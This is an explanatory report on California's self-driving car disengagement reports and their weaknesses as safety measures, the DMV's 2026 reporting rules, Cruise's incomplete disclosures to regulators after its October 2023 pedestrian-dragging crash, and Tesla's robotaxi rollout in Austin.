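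The change of definition also makes Apple's later progress hard to interpret. For 2019 Apple reported 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles, or 118 miles per disengagement. Claims Journal compared this with one mile the year before, but it is 17 times worse than the figure for the second half of 2018. Apple may have chosen harder routes, released worse software or changed its count again. Fortune (2021) reported a further rise to 145 miles in 2020 and took it as a sign of better technology in those test settings, but that rise is tiny compared with the effect of the new definition.

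### Lowering the rate without a safer car

The best-documented way for a company to lower its reported disengagement rate is to read the rule more narrowly, and Apple's report is the clearest case. Apple's reading is defensible, because takeovers that drivers are ordered to make at every construction zone give the public little information about danger. But two companies with identical cars could report rates that differ by a factor of thousands, and both could say they had followed the rule.

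Waymo's filing also documents counterfactual replay, but the effect on the total is undocumented. Waymo had a good engineering reason to use replay, because its staff needed to find the important takeovers among thousands of others. But Waymo also built the simulator and chose its assumptions, and it benefited from a low count.

A company could also test outside California, where its miles would not appear in the reports. Waymo (2019), the largest developer, wrote that its cars drove six million road miles in 2018, 1.2 million of them in California, so the reports left out about four-fifths of its driving that year. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida had become hubs for testing partly because they did not require disclosure. This does not show that any company moved its worst software out of California to protect its rate. Testing in several states can also make a company's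 California rate worse than its overall rate. In an article critical of the reports, the law firm Fenwick (2020) quotes the reporter Jack Stewart, who imagined a company trying out buggy new software near its Californian headquarters while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona.

Companies had a documented incentive to test on easier roads, but no documentation shows that they did so to improve their figures. Fenwick says that some companies accused competitors of choosing less difficult miles over time to make it look as if they were improving, but names no companies. Driving easier miles would certainly improve the reported rate. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 10,000 in a quiet suburb. If the company does 80% of its driving in the centre, it will report one disengagement every 1,220 miles. If it does 80% in the suburb, it will report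 one every 3,571 miles with the same software. Because companies did not report miles by road type, outsiders could not have corrected for this.

The same problem affects honest comparisons. Cruise did almost all its 2018 testing in San Francisco and told the state that it looked for the hardest situations there. Waymo had driven the vast majority of its 2016 miles in and around suburban Mountain View. Cruise's disengagement rate in 2018 was about twice Waymo's, but the difference may be due more to the roads than to the cars.

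The last method is to have drivers intervene less. Here too, companies have an incentive, but no case is documented. Chris Urmson of Aurora, who once led Google's project, told Claims Journal that judging companies by the rate puts pressure on the people in the vehicles, who might wonder whether to "just engage at that moment". He may have meant that they would hesitate to take control, or to switch on the autonomous mode in a difficult spot. Either would improve the rate, and the first would make the test more dangerous. Under the written policies that Waymo and Apple described to the state, however, drivers were to take over whenever they had doubts. That instruction does less harm to a company's reported rate if the company later leaves most of the resulting takeovers out of its report.

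### What researchers found in the data

Academic researchers used the reports heavily because they had little other data. The state set no categories for causes, so successive studies invented their own to make sense of the descriptions, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) used language-processing software to extract causes and effects from the reports released from 2014 to 2020. It calls the raw data thorough and specific. Fenwick was more critical, noting that Toyota's research institute described almost all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", while the start-up Pony.ai explained each one in detail.

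Several early findings are weaker than they sound. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) and Favarò and colleagues (2018) found that a company's cumulative disengagements rose with its cumulative miles, but two running totals that can only grow will nearly always rise together. Dixit and colleagues (2016) found that months with many automatic disengagements also had many manual ones. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* presents this as evidence about drivers' trust in the cars, but a month with more driving would produce more of both regardless of trust. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) recounts an earlier analysis that found a strong correlation between autonomous miles and accidents. That is also expected, because more driving gives more chances for accidents. The correlation does not show that a company with a lower disengagement rate has fewer accidents.

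Rates per mile are more informative than counts. Banerjee and colleagues found that over three years the rate fell as companies accumulated miles, but not to the manufacturers' own targets. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) reported about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for both Waymo and Cruise from December 2017 to November 2019, when each drove more than a million miles.

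*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* also describes a survey which found that automatic disengagements had become rarer with experience while the rate of manual ones stayed high. This resembles the split in Waymo's 2016 filing. The researchers attributed the difference to a continuing lack of trust in the technology. Another possible explanation is that companies learned to fix the faults their cars could detect before they learned to fix the others. The reports don't include enough detail about each takeover to determine which explanation is right.

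### Why a falling rate can be dangerous

Zhao and colleagues showed that statistical models fitted to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements could forecast later disengagements, which they consider useful for planning road tests. They also agree that many disengagements are near misses, from which engineers can learn before anybody gets hurt. But they call it wrong and "potentially dangerous" to treat the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety, because doing so is misleading and gives companies a reason to improve the rate instead of the car.

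Their main argument is that the rate measures the car and its supervisor together. Some takeovers are unnecessary, because the driver lacks confidence in the car or finds the ride uncomfortable. Some dangerous situations never appear in the data, because neither the car nor the driver noticed them and luck prevented a crash. In the terms used earlier, and assuming that a company reports every takeover,

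disengagements = harmful errors × catch rate + unnecessary takeovers

Suppose a car makes 100 harmful errors in 100,000 miles. Its drivers catch 95 of them and take control unnecessarily another 50 times, so the company reports 145 disengagements, or one every 690 miles. A year later, the same software makes another 100 errors over the same distance, but the drivers have come to trust it. They catch only 80 of the errors and take control unnecessarily just 20 times, so the company reports 100 disengagements, or one every 1,000 miles. The reported disengagement rate has fallen by almost a third, while the number of errors the drivers missed has risen from 5 to 20.

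Zhao and colleagues expect something like this to happen as software gets better. A driver who rarely has to act will probably lose track of the situation, recognize danger more slowly, and trust the car more readily to handle it. The disengagement rate then exaggerates how much the software has improved. If the company removes the driver at that point, it bases the decision on figures that partly reflect the driver's weaker supervision.

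Zhao and colleagues' second argument is that a rate that has fallen for years shows only that updates have helped on average. The decision to remove a driver depends on the latest version, and any update can make a car worse. A forecast based on the trend will not reflect such a change until failures arrive sooner than predicted. To use the trend as safety evidence, a company would need a sound argument that every update reduces hazardous failures. They say that nobody has yet devised one and that it may be infeasible.

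A company could still make better use of these records by removing the spurious takeovers from its logs and adding the hazards that everyone missed. An assessor could then use the corrected trend as one input among others. Waymo used its replay to remove spurious takeovers. Adding missed hazards is harder because it means searching uneventful driving for errors that had no consequences, and California never asked companies to do that.

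### The dispute over the reports' value

The companies came to dislike the reports. In early 2020 Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called them "woefully inadequate" for most purposes beyond the department's own, and said it was a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Urmson thought the disengagement rate was a misguided measure of progress. Waymo announced that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into what its cars could do.

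Earlier, Waymo (2017) had offered that year's report as one indication of progress, and two years later the company wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. It already wanted people to look at other data as well, and it stressed in its filing for 2016 that it was not trying to minimize disengagements. Disappointment with its own figures does not explain why it later dismissed the measure, because its rate had just improved again. Cruise's rate had also more than halved. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid and others "come across as disingenuous", because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each event.

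Defenders mostly conceded the reports' faults but argued that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal called them the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. Adam Scow of Consumer Watchdog told Bigelow that, apart from the occasional tragedy, people were "in the dark" about testing in other states. There were partial exceptions, such as a quarterly report that the developer nuTonomy (2019) published in Boston, which covered takeovers as well as crashes. The company stated that its cars had no unanticipated failures in late 2018 and treated takeovers for known software limitations separately, so its report raised the same problem of definition.

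The reports did reveal things that companies had not volunteered. They showed that Waymo alone drove over 95% of the test miles in 2016, as IEEE Spectrum noted. They also showed which companies had stopped testing or never started, including Lyft, which reported no autonomous driving for 2018. Apple, usually secretive, had to disclose how many miles its cars had driven and how often its drivers took over.

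The reports also gave causes for the disengagements. Waymo attributed 51 of its 124 disengagements in 2016 to software discrepancies, 30 to unwanted manoeuvres by the car, 20 to errors of perception, 10 to reckless behaviour by other road users and one to weather. These labels are vague, but they suggest that the car's software caused far more disengagements than weather or reckless road users did.

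Campaigners could use the figures to question a company's plans. In January 2016, while Google was arguing for cars without steering wheels, John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog pointed out that its technology had failed 272 times in 15 months and that drivers had felt compelled to step in 69 times. These figures, from Google's own filing, showed that the company still relied on its drivers, though not how dangerous its cars would be without them. Automotive Testing Technology International later quoted the group's view that such reports give the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology".

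California made little formal use of the disengagement rate, so a high rate could embarrass a company without triggering a review. During the 2017 rulemaking, someone proposed that companies have to resubmit their safety assessments if they exceeded a set number of disengagements per mile. The California DMV did not adopt the idea, replying that federal regulators had made such assessments voluntary.

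Several critics wanted better reports rather than none. Pete Kelly, an automotive analyst quoted by Claims Journal, thought policymakers should specify when a driver should take control and require fuller descriptions of what the car had done. In 2019 two California motoring clubs asked the department to make the reports more specific and consistent, for example by sorting causes into categories, so that people could compare them over time and between manufacturers. The department answered that its form already provided for this. The following year, Fenwick went through the reports and found that the most common explanation was "perception discrepancy", which could mean anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction.

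## What California required instead from 2026

When the California DMV formally proposed new rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2025, it still planned to collect disengagement reports. It adopted the rules without them on 28 April 2026. The DMV said the industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports. Companies argued that disengagements, system failures and "immobilizations" (when a driverless car gets stuck in the road) all capture much the same event, in which the software stops driving. They said disengagements had the weakest link to safety of the three, because test drivers often take over for routine reasons. The department accepted this and kept the reports on system failures and immobilizations.

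The companies' argument leaves out takeovers in which nothing has broken. Suppose a test car is working as designed but misjudges a cyclist's path, and the driver brakes. The old rule covered this if safety required the driver to act. Under the new rules, the event may go unreported, because the car is not stuck and the company can say it did not malfunction. Yet errors the car does not detect matter most to a decision to remove drivers, and Waymo's report for 2016 gave little evidence that they were becoming rarer.

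### The new reports

Companies now send the state six kinds of report, depending on their permit. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers testing with and without a driver, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers deployment, including paid rides, freight and sales to the public.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
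|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that made a person take over | Monthly | No | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilized vehicles | No | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Miles driven autonomously | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes in California | By federal deadlines | By federal deadlines | By federal deadlines |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

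Cars at Levels 3, 4 and 5 all drive themselves, but only Level 3 cars need a person in the driver's seat who can take over when asked.

### System failures

The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". When a failure leads the test driver to take over, the company must report the time, the location to within about 11 metres, and the cause, in language a non-technical reader can follow.

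One clause requires companies to report every failure regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened, so they can no longer leave out a failure because a simulated replay ended without a crash. But they still have to decide whether a malfunction occurred, and the rules include no method for doing so. The list of permitted causes makes this harder because it includes the weather and the actions of other road users, which are not malfunctions. If a company's drivers take over 20 times after a component or program fails, 30 times because the car has misjudged the traffic, and 50 times as a precaution, the company could report 20 failures, or 50 if it treats misjudgments as malfunctions.

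The count also still depends on the drivers, because they do not take over when they fail to notice a malfunction. The new reports do not include drivers' reaction times, which earlier reports did.

### Immobilized vehicles

A driverless car counts as immobilized when it stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company reports how long the car stood there, what was tried first, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. Until now, the department learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 8 June.

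This measure leaves companies less room for interpretation, because bystanders can see a stranded car and the person who comes to move it. But a car that set off again by itself would not count as immobilized under the new definition, however long it had blocked the road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. According to the Assembly's paper, the cars ultimately completed their trips. The rules are unclear about a car that moves after advice from a remote assistant, because such a car does not fit the definition, but the report lists a remote assistant's command as one way to clear the lane.

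A California DMV memo to manufacturers (2026) lists reports on crashes, hard braking, mileage and immobilizations for driverless testing, but none on system failures. A driverless test car could therefore suffer a serious fault, pull out of traffic, stop gently at the kerb and appear in none of the event reports. This omission matters because nearly half of the 9 million test miles in the last disengagement reports were driverless.

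### Hard braking

A braking event counts if the software slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking at more than 5 m/s², roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. At 5 m/s², a car takes 0.6 seconds to lose that much speed. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

Of all the new measures, the braking report gives companies the least discretion. Instruments record the speed and deceleration, so nobody has to decide whether the car had a good reason to brake. The report also gives the type of object that triggered the braking, with "no recognized object" as one option, along with its distance and closing speed. An outsider could use this to distinguish braking for a pedestrian from braking for nothing. Needless braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. The Assembly's paper cites a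 study of self-driving car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022, 58% of which were rear-end collisions.

The department narrowed the measure during the rulemaking. It worried that reports of harmless braking would mislead the public, and it limited the rule to faster roads, where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision. That limit excludes many of the city streets where self-driving cars meet pedestrians and cyclists. The department also dropped a requirement for companies to explain what caused each event and what they had done in response, after hearing that this would take too much manual work.

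Supervisors can still influence the figures under a physical threshold. Only braking by the software counts, so an event goes unreported if the driver sees the danger first and brakes. Nothing is reported either if the car should have braked but didn't. A company could also lower its count by making the software brake more gently, which would be an improvement if the car detected hazards earlier but dangerous if it simply reacted less.

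A company must report braking events regularly while it tests its vehicles and submit the previous 12 months of events when it applies to deploy them, but the deployment rules do not require regular reports afterwards. The state therefore loses its best-defined warning sign just as the vehicles enter public service, often with nobody on board to supervise them.

### Miles, crashes and police notices

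Companies must now also report the miles they drive in commercial service, which fills one of the largest gaps in the old system. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to September 2025, according to the Assembly's paper, and the disengagement reports left out all the miles it drove under its deployment permit.

But companies still report one total per vehicle for each period, without separating highways from city streets, so a company can improve its rates by moving its cars to easier roads. The regular reports also omit the software version, though companies must state it when they register a test vehicle and the department can ask for it after an incident.

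Companies send California the same crash reports that they send to NHTSA. California's requirement will remain even if the federal government abolishes its own. Companies must also keep for three years the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a crash, and the department can ask to see it. Manufacturers argued that reporting crashes in other states would be burdensome and irrelevant to safety, and the department limited the regular reports to crashes in California.

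Police notices add a record created by someone outside the company. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving vehicle apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the vehicle, and the company must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to both the company and the department. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no specified penalty, and police have no clear way to confirm that a company has forwarded one. The number of notices will also depend on how many officers see the vehicles and choose to issue notices, so it is not a violation rate.

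### Permits in stages

The 2026 rules require a company to test with a driver, then without one, before it can deploy driverless vehicles, and they set a minimum mileage for each stage.

| Vehicle | Miles with a driver before driverless testing | Driverless miles before driverless deployment | Miles before expanding a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
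| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy truck (over 10,000 lb) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

These distances are too short to show that a vehicle is safe. By the rule of three, a light vehicle that finished its 50,000 supervised miles without a crash could still have a true rate of one crash every 17,000 miles or so. The software alone could crash much more often, because the test drivers may have prevented some crashes. The rules also set no maximum number of crashes, failures or braking events. The miles must cover all the intended operating conditions, but the rules set no minimum for each condition, so a company could drive most of the miles on its easiest roads.

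Truck companies can drive in other states for up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each stage, if they give California the same reports for those miles. The old disengagement reports did not cover driving outside California. The new rule partly fixes this, but companies choose which out-of-state testing to submit.

Reaching the required mileage only allows a company to apply. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the department decides whether an application is sufficient. To approve deployment, the department must find no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. Besides the test data, its main evidence is a description of the company's safety case, covering 14 areas including testing, cybersecurity and incident response. For driverless vehicles, the company must also explain what triggers remote assistance and state the average and maximum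 connection delay.

Companies objected that this went further than industry definitions of a safety case. The department rejected the objection but made two concessions. First, applicants do not have to submit all their evidence, which "may be highly technical and voluminous". The department can hire outside experts to review the description, but those experts might not see the tests behind a claim unless the department asks for more. Second, the department dropped a plan to make companies send a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, after companies complained that "material" was unclear. A company might therefore update its software while the state still has a description of an earlier version.

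The state can also move a company back a stage. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and the Assembly's paper counts only two companies it had acted against, Pony.ai and Cruise. Now it can cut a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle under certain conditions. The state could therefore respond to a bad month of data by requiring closer supervision without shutting the company down, although the rules do not specify what would count as a bad month.

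### Reactions and public access

Developers of self-driving trucks welcomed the rules, which lifted a ban on heavy self-driving vehicles. Aurora told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), that it was "encouraged to see a regulatory path being established". Kodiak said the rules gave clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Waymo said it was reviewing them. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, vowed to take legal action. Inside Global Tech reports that leading state and federal politicians promised to overturn the rules.

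The Assembly's paper for the June hearing describes the end of disengagement reports without objecting to it. The doubts it raises about data concern the police notices. It also warns of a public backlash if the state fails to use its new powers properly.

In California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department's director, Steve Gordon, said the rules would enhance transparency. The rules give the department more information, and more often, but their reporting sections specify only what companies must send to the department, not what the department must publish. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–24 session that did not become law, would have required the department to publish all the reports it received under the bill in an open electronic format.

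The new monthly reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be 26 August if the rules took effect on adoption. The first quarterly reports were due on 30 September. Companies should have filed several sets of reports by early December 2026, but the department does not appear to have published any. Outsiders may be able to obtain copies under the California Public Records Act. Companies can redact what they consider confidential business information if they justify the redactions to the department.

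## Cruise in 2023: a regulator dependent on the company's account

Until California publishes its new reports, the public depends on the DMV to check what companies tell the agency. Supporters of confidential access consider this enough, because a regulator can examine a company's records on the public's behalf. Cruise's conduct in October 2023 tests that view. The day after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, Cruise privately briefed several public bodies. The DMV, which had issued the car's permit, learned of the dragging from another agency.

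The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with the state. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. An engineering consultancy, Exponent, reconstructed the crash from Cruise's data. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) pointed out that General Motors, Cruise's owner, was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and that GM's internal discussions are missing from the report.

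### From safety drivers to paid rides

Cruise first tested its cars with safety drivers. To carry passengers, it also needed permits from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. The CPUC issued its first driverless pilot permit to Cruise in June 2021, and driverless rides began in San Francisco that September. In June 2022, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* allowed Cruise to charge fares on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

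On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved paid service around the clock, finding in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) that Cruise had met the requirements and submitted a complete passenger safety plan. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck, according to the California State Assembly's background paper. The DMV could not yet order Cruise to shrink its fleet, so it persuaded the company to halve it.

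Cruise later described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate as high as about one per million miles. The figure also leaves out close calls. When NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October, it cited four incidents in which Cruise's cars might not have been cautious enough around pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them to NHTSA, while the other two had appeared only on social media.

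### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing at 5th and Market Streets against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car began to respond a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car ran over her and stopped for a tenth of a second at most. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying put. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led it to search for somewhere else to stop. It drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph, and stopped for good when it detected that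 one wheel was turning differently from the others.

Exponent thought that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. The second movement lasted about seven seconds, so a safety driver would probably have had time to stop the car sooner.

Cruise's remote staff did not prevent the accident. Cruise told the DMV that remote assistance was connected to the car at the time but gave input only after the car's final stop. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one remote worker saw the woman "flung onto hood of AV" and could hear the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of the two remote workers whose recollections appear in those notes, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

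### What each agency saw

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had apparently moved with the woman beneath it. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a link to a 45-second video of the dragging from nine cameras. More than 100 employees had received this information before the main government briefings. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue". The team nevertheless decided to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

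| Audience | First briefing | What Cruise showed or told them | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Night of 2 October | A 21-second clip that ended before the dragging | Never |
| Mayor's office | 3 October, morning | The full video, with connection problems | Did not ask for it |
| NHTSA | 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | A video that cut out before the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
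| California DMV and Highway Patrol | 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | 13 October |
| CPUC | 3 October, about 12:30 p.m. | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times | Watched it at the briefing |

Only the city officials asked about the dragging that day. A fire official wondered whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise replayed the video as many as half a dozen times. When an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, Cruise confirmed that it was. A Cruise employee who was also watching for the first time found the second movement "very obvious". The video was therefore clear enough to inform a regulator who saw all of it.

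Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were less informative than the video. NHTSA asks on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise omitted the dragging from its first report, filed about an hour after it sent the video. A paralegal who said he had not known about the dragging drafted that report, which senior staff had to approve. In the ten-day report, Cruise said it had no updates. It first described the dragging in its report of 3 November, after GM urged it to do so.

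The CPUC's analyst swore that Cruise's employee neither showed nor offered her any video during their phone call. The employee says that he offered and she declined, and internal messages from later in October support him. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days and objected to a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared" the full video. The analyst's declaration, filed with the CPUC (2023), states that Cruise provided the video only in response to a data request.

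Cruise kept telling reporters on 3 October that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact, although senior communications staff knew by then that it had moved again. The public apparently first learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes reported a city politician's account.

### The dispute over the video

The California DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage it saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise participants who remembered the showing said they had played the full video, but one remembered it as the department did. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer and could not determine which account was right. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) treats it as fact that state officials saw the full video, but the evidence does not establish this.

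Some evidence favours Cruise. On 13 October, when the company presented a different video with six camera views, a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. This suggests officials had seen at least part of the full video, though it may not have played to the end. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that a poor connection had probably kept the officials from seeing the dragging. Several participants also recalled officials looking away in shock.

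The firm considered the argument over the video "beside the point", because Cruise never told the department about the dragging. The argument was possible only because Cruise had shown the video by sharing its screen and had not left a copy. With a copy, officials could have watched the video again, and either side could have proved what Cruise had provided.

On 10 October, the DMV asked for a copy of the footage from all nine cameras, from 60 seconds before contact until the police told the remote assistant to disable the car. Cruise asked to show the footage before uploading it. The six-camera version it presented lacked the lower front views, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. Cruise uploaded the 45-second video later that day, after officials insisted.

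Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators about the dragging. The firm thought it implausible that Cruise would hide the video from one agency while sending it to another on the same day. However, interviewees told the firm that a colleague who attended the DMV briefing had said something like "we dodged a bullet". Luu, an engineer who summarized the report, thinks Cruise probably behaved more openly than most major technology companies would have.

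### Penalties

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | 24 October 2023 | Suspension of driverless testing and deployment permits | Cars unsafe for public operation; misrepresentation of safety information |
| CPUC | 20 June 2024 | $112,500 | Incomplete information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | 26 September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two crash reports that omitted the dragging |
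| U.S. Attorney's Office | November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false record in a federal investigation |

Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. It eventually paid the maximum of $7,500 a day, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, and that Cruise had paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement.

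NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added necessary information about the software's role or performance that four of them had left out. Those four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries.

The criminal case went further than Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise, which had found no proof of intent to mislead. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced the agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

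The business consequences were larger than the fines. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the company dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. Cruise never regained California's permission to drive without a human, and GM later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

### How often remote staff helped

In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise's workers intervened to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, citing two people familiar with the operation. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied online that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. He said the cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it, that many resolved the problem before a person looked, and that other requests needed only a quick confirmation.

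Both figures can be right. A car averaging 10 mph in city traffic takes 30 minutes to drive 5 miles, and 2% to 4% of that time is 36 to 72 seconds. One request of about a minute every 5 miles would fit both figures, but the mileage figure makes the cars sound far more dependent on people than the percentage does. To judge how dependent the cars were, an outsider would need to know how many requests there were, how long they lasted, how many a person answered and how often the answer changed what the car did.

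Neither figure is comparable to the 12,221 miles per disengagement that Cruise reported for 2019, because a car can get advice without leaving autonomous mode. A company could therefore report very few disengagements while its cars sent requests for help several times an hour. The public did not learn how often Cruise's cars did so until almost three months after the CPUC approved the expansion.

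### What public reports and raw records would have revealed

A public reporting rule could have required Cruise to disclose the remote-help figures before that decision, along with the number of stranded cars and close calls with pedestrians. NHTSA later required some comparable data from Cruise under the consent order. The company had to report its miles and number of vehicles by postal code, separate driving with a safety operator from driving without one, and list material software updates and known traffic violations. These reports went to the regulator, but a public version would have let outsiders check whether Cruise's record came from driving on easy streets or under supervision.

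Such a rule would have been less reliable at revealing the dragging. Cruise did not have to file the state's crash form, because the car was operating under a deployment permit. Requiring the form would have closed that gap, but Cruise might have repeated the incomplete description it gave NHTSA. Publishing the form immediately would have helped, because city officials had seen the full video and could have contradicted the description. But outsiders can't be relied on to catch every omission, since Cruise filed four other incomplete reports and added the missing details only when it reviewed its own files.

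If Cruise had been required to hand over complete raw records, the DMV would have had evidence of the dragging without relying on the company to mention it. The department's request of 10 October comes close to a workable rule, because it specified the cameras and the start and end of the footage. To explain the crash, investigators also needed the software's logs, which revealed the map error and showed that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The remote assistance recordings would also have been useful, as would the more than 100 photographs and videos that a contractor took at the scene.

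Much of this material should stay confidential, if only to protect the injured woman. The case is evidence against letting a company choose what its regulator sees, but not against confidential access itself. NHTSA had the full video on the afternoon of 3 October and later told Cruise that it had learned of the dragging from that video.

In 2023 the department took a week to ask for the footage, and Cruise took three more days to hand it over. Under the 2026 rules, the department still has to ask for a crash's sensor data.

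## Tesla's robotaxis in Texas, 2025 to 2026

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, Texas had no permit system comparable to Nevada's, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. California, by contrast, could suspend Cruise's permits. Over the next 14 months, Tesla apparently removed all its human monitors from the cars in Austin. It announced the milestones but did not publish the size of its fleet or how often remote staff stepped in. It also kept its descriptions of all crashes secret until May 2026.

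### From a monitored car to an empty one

At the launch, a monitor sat in the front passenger seat and other staff watched remotely. Both could take control, according to Reuters (2026), which interviewed a former engineer and nine people who had labelled driving videos for Tesla. In the months before the launch, staff had filmed and annotated the small service area in detail, so even a clean record there would be weak evidence of how the cars would drive elsewhere.

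Tesla also measured how much its software depended on people, but the public did not see the results. Screens in its Utah office displayed the miles between driver interventions for Full Self-Driving (FSD). Customers use this software under their own supervision, and the robotaxis run a modified version of it. One former employee told Reuters that the figure went "up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement.

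Reports disagree about where the monitor sat during crashes in July 2025 and January 2026. TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) places the monitor behind the wheel both times, while WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* places the monitor in the passenger seat. The seat matters because a person behind the wheel can steer and brake normally, and so can prevent more crashes.

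In December 2025 Elon Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that public rides without a monitor in the car began on 22 January 2026. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the change applied to "a few" vehicles. Hurd's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) reports that a rider's video showed other cars following the robotaxis with monitors on board. Musk's announcement had not mentioned these cars. If the people in them could stop the robotaxis, Tesla had only moved its supervisors to another car.

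Many rides still had a human monitor. In May, Reuters saw monitors in some cars in Austin, where city officials said the fleet had about 50 cars. In January, Musk had claimed that Tesla had 500 robotaxis across Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, but the Bay Area cars had human drivers.

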